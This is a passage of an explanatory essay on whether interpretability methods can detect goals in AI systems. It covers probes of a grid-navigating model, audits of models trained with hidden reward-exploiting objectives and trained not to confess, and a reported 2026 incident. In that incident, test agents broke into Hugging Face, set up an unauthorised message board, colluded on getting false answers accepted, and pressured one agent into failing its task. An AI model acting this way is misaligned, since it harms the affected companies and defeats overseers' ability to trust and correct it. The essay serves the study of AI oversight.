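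The model chose worse moves as the grids grew larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model's skill did not depend on a particular layout.

For the decoding test, the researchers trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began its written reasoning. Each probe was given the coordinates of a square and had to predict what was there. A small neural network classified up to about 76% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe on the same grids. The resulting maps marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and showed walls poorly, but the most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the real one.

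After the model had written its reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% to 60%, but another probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 42% to 66% (guessing would give 25%). Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, though the probe still got all of the first five moves right only 7% of the time. The model apparently forms a rough picture of the grid and a vague plan, then focuses on the next move.

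The researchers next computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Obstacle density | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
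| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But some matches would occur by chance. On a nearly open grid, two of the four moves are usually best, so about half of the mistakes would match a best move even on an unrelated map. In a maze without loops, only one move is best, so about a quarter would match. The decoded maps match more of the mistakes than chance would predict, by a wide margin on the open grids and a small one in the mazes.

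The prediction results also give reason to doubt that the maps capture the model's beliefs. If they did, they should predict its moves better than the real grid does. Averaged over the five sizes, the maps predict 82.5% of moves and the real grid predicts 86.9%. The researchers suggest that picking a single square for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. The maps' predictions improve when several candidate squares are allowed, but allowing more candidates also lets more moves count as correct.

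The intervention test gave the weakest support. The researchers took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. In 456 attempts at a single layer, the model never changed its move. Copying activations at every layer did change the move, but only at the positions where the model reads the grid or immediately before it answers. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is much like showing it another grid, so this doesn't reveal where the goal is represented. The information may be spread over many layers, or the probes may read a by-product that the model doesn't use.

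The whole grid was visible throughout, so there was little chance for the model's beliefs to differ from its input. The researchers had tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model kept retracing its steps and walking into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also did this.

### A key that opens nothing

One result in the same study makes it less clear what counts as a goal. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key.

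The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds. About 97% of the model's moves in these grids were optimal, so its moves towards the useless key were only about 2% of the total. A random step would also bring it closer to the key about half the time.

When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. So it tends to take a key that lies on a shortest route and usually leaves one that requires a detour.

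The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't fully suppress this association. A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt. It described how keys and doors work even when there was no door, and it stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. The model may therefore have taken some of the detours because it read the instructions carelessly while pursuing the goal it had been given.

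A second goal should have effects that a bias or a misreading would not. The model should consistently take a longer detour for a key, find a new route to it if a wall blocks the old one, and continue to collect keys when the prompt doesn't mention doors. Changing the model's internal representation of the key should redirect the detour. None of the experiments tested for these effects, and the model took only short detours for keys, which suggests a bias. In shard theory, the difference between a bias and a goal would be one of degree, since a weak pull towards keys is a weak shard.

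### Can a classifier detect goal-directedness?

All these studies began with a candidate goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead ask whether a network is pursuing any goal at all. They compare two ways in which someone might have produced a policy $\pi$. One is to pick it at random. The other is to invent a reward that is zero almost everywhere and take a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The policy's goal-directedness is

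$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random choice})}$$

If both origins are equally likely beforehand, a classifier can estimate the ratio $G$. When it gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a sparse reward, the estimate of $G$ is $0.9/0.1$, or 9. In artificial worlds with 10 states, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay in its current state. Policies with a high $G$ did so less often and kept more states within reach.

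Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. In some copies the loss covered one random token per text, and in others it covered every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of model by their activations, and could still do so for models trained on a different set of problems. It also gave intermediate scores to models whose loss covered ten tokens, although it had not been trained on any such models.

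This shows that a style of training leaves a recognisable trace. Detecting that trace is far from detecting goals, because scoring one word of a solution instead of all of them doesn't give a model a different goal. The definition also depends on the intentional stance, since it is based on how well a reward describes a policy, so the classifier uses internal evidence to estimate a fact about behaviour.

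Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, but it did no better than chance. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can implement the same goal in many different ways. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, and anyone could identify its task by running it on a few examples of each, so the weights did contain the information that the classifier failed to extract.

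They make a better argument from biology, citing research in which mice learned the general structure of a task and their brains tracked how far through it they were, apparently without needing to represent the goal itself. A courier that worked this way might deliver every parcel without having any internal representation of that outcome for engineers to find. On the realist account it would have no goal, which is awkward if it delivers just as persistently as a courier that has one.

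### The list of candidates

The engineers can probe only for goals they have thought of. They can train one probe for the customer and another for the blue door, but only if they have realised that the door might matter. Rajcic and Søgaard object that both behavioural and internal methods assume goals can be listed and specified. The list could be very long. If a house has 20 features and the courier may seek, avoid or ignore each one, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

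Chalmers says a solution would have to provide propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system by its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the parcel is with the customer". A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or thinking it 80% likely. The ideal is a "thought log" that records these attitudes as they occur. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

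Most current methods find only concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has started differs greatly from one that wants a war to start.

Methods for interpreting activations usually rely on what information a state carries or how the system uses it. A state carries information about cats if it is active when cats are present. Its use is what it leads the system to do, which researchers test by intervening on the state. Probes rely mainly on information, so training one requires examples in which researchers already know whether a proposition is true. Such examples are easy to get for a wall in a grid. For a desire, researchers would need examples of systems they already knew to have it, and Chalmers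 sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals without that knowledge.

Sparse autoencoders avoid part of the problem because they don't need a list in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce another network's activations using a large set of units, very few of which can be active at once. The largest that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the 34 million seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though Claude itself was used to judge this. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge.

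That unit clearly affects behaviour, but it would be odd to say that amplifying it gave the model a desire about the bridge. An autoencoder for the courier might similarly produce a "blue door" unit without anyone specifying it in advance. The engineers would then have a candidate to test, but they still wouldn't know whether the courier wants blue doors or merely detects them.

Another objection is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing in its head would represent cheese. Chalmers answers worries of this kind by saying that an interpreter can include facts about the environment or settle for a narrower description. For the courier's variable $z$ before the repainting, that description might be "the kind of house with a blue door where hand-overs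 work". This description is accurate, and the engineers can see from it that the question of whether the goal is the customer or the door has no answer yet.

### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers can test these methods by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is a good reason to call this an objective rather than a set of habits. Four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Those three used adversarial prompts and searches of the training data as well as sparse autoencoders.

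*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 language models with hidden behaviours, many of them trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only question the model from outside, especially ones that use other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

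Access to a network's internals has advantages in principle, but it doesn't yet give auditors a reliable one. The audits also test for goals that the researchers planted, so the findings can be checked. There is no such check for a goal that arises by accident in ordinary training, and that goal may be a mixture that no short description fits.

### Motives in the agents' own records

Investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check their conclusions against. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that they did so to steal solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a contractor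 from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring system worked.

Both motives explain the break-in, so the break-in alone doesn't show which one the agents had. The investigators relied on what the agents had written, both in their reasoning and on a message board the agents had set up without permission. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that worked together on ways to get false answers accepted and divided up the research into the scoring system. The break-in became part of that research.

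Records like these come close to a thought log, because they already state goals and beliefs in words. Chalmers warns that written reasoning often misrepresents the process that produced an answer and leaves out important attitudes. One agent in the report wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. An observer could take that sentence as evidence that the agent had a goal of serving the group, but the agent might instead have been continuing the conversation in the way the other messages suggested.

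The records were also too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They did not notice it lying, but according to Mother Jones they weren't confident they would have noticed. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says that the agents' reasoning often swayed it. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of a two-month episode. The conclusion about motive is a reasonable reading of the agents' texts, but nobody has confirmed it by examining their activations.

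Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

METR had already proposed, according to The Decoder, that investigators be able to run the models and study the training data as well as read transcripts. They would investigate which "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. With that access, they could distinguish between the two explanations of the attack, just as a green door distinguishes between the courier's possible goals. In a sealed simulation, they could give some agents the solutions and others a full description of the scoring system, then see which agents stopped looking.
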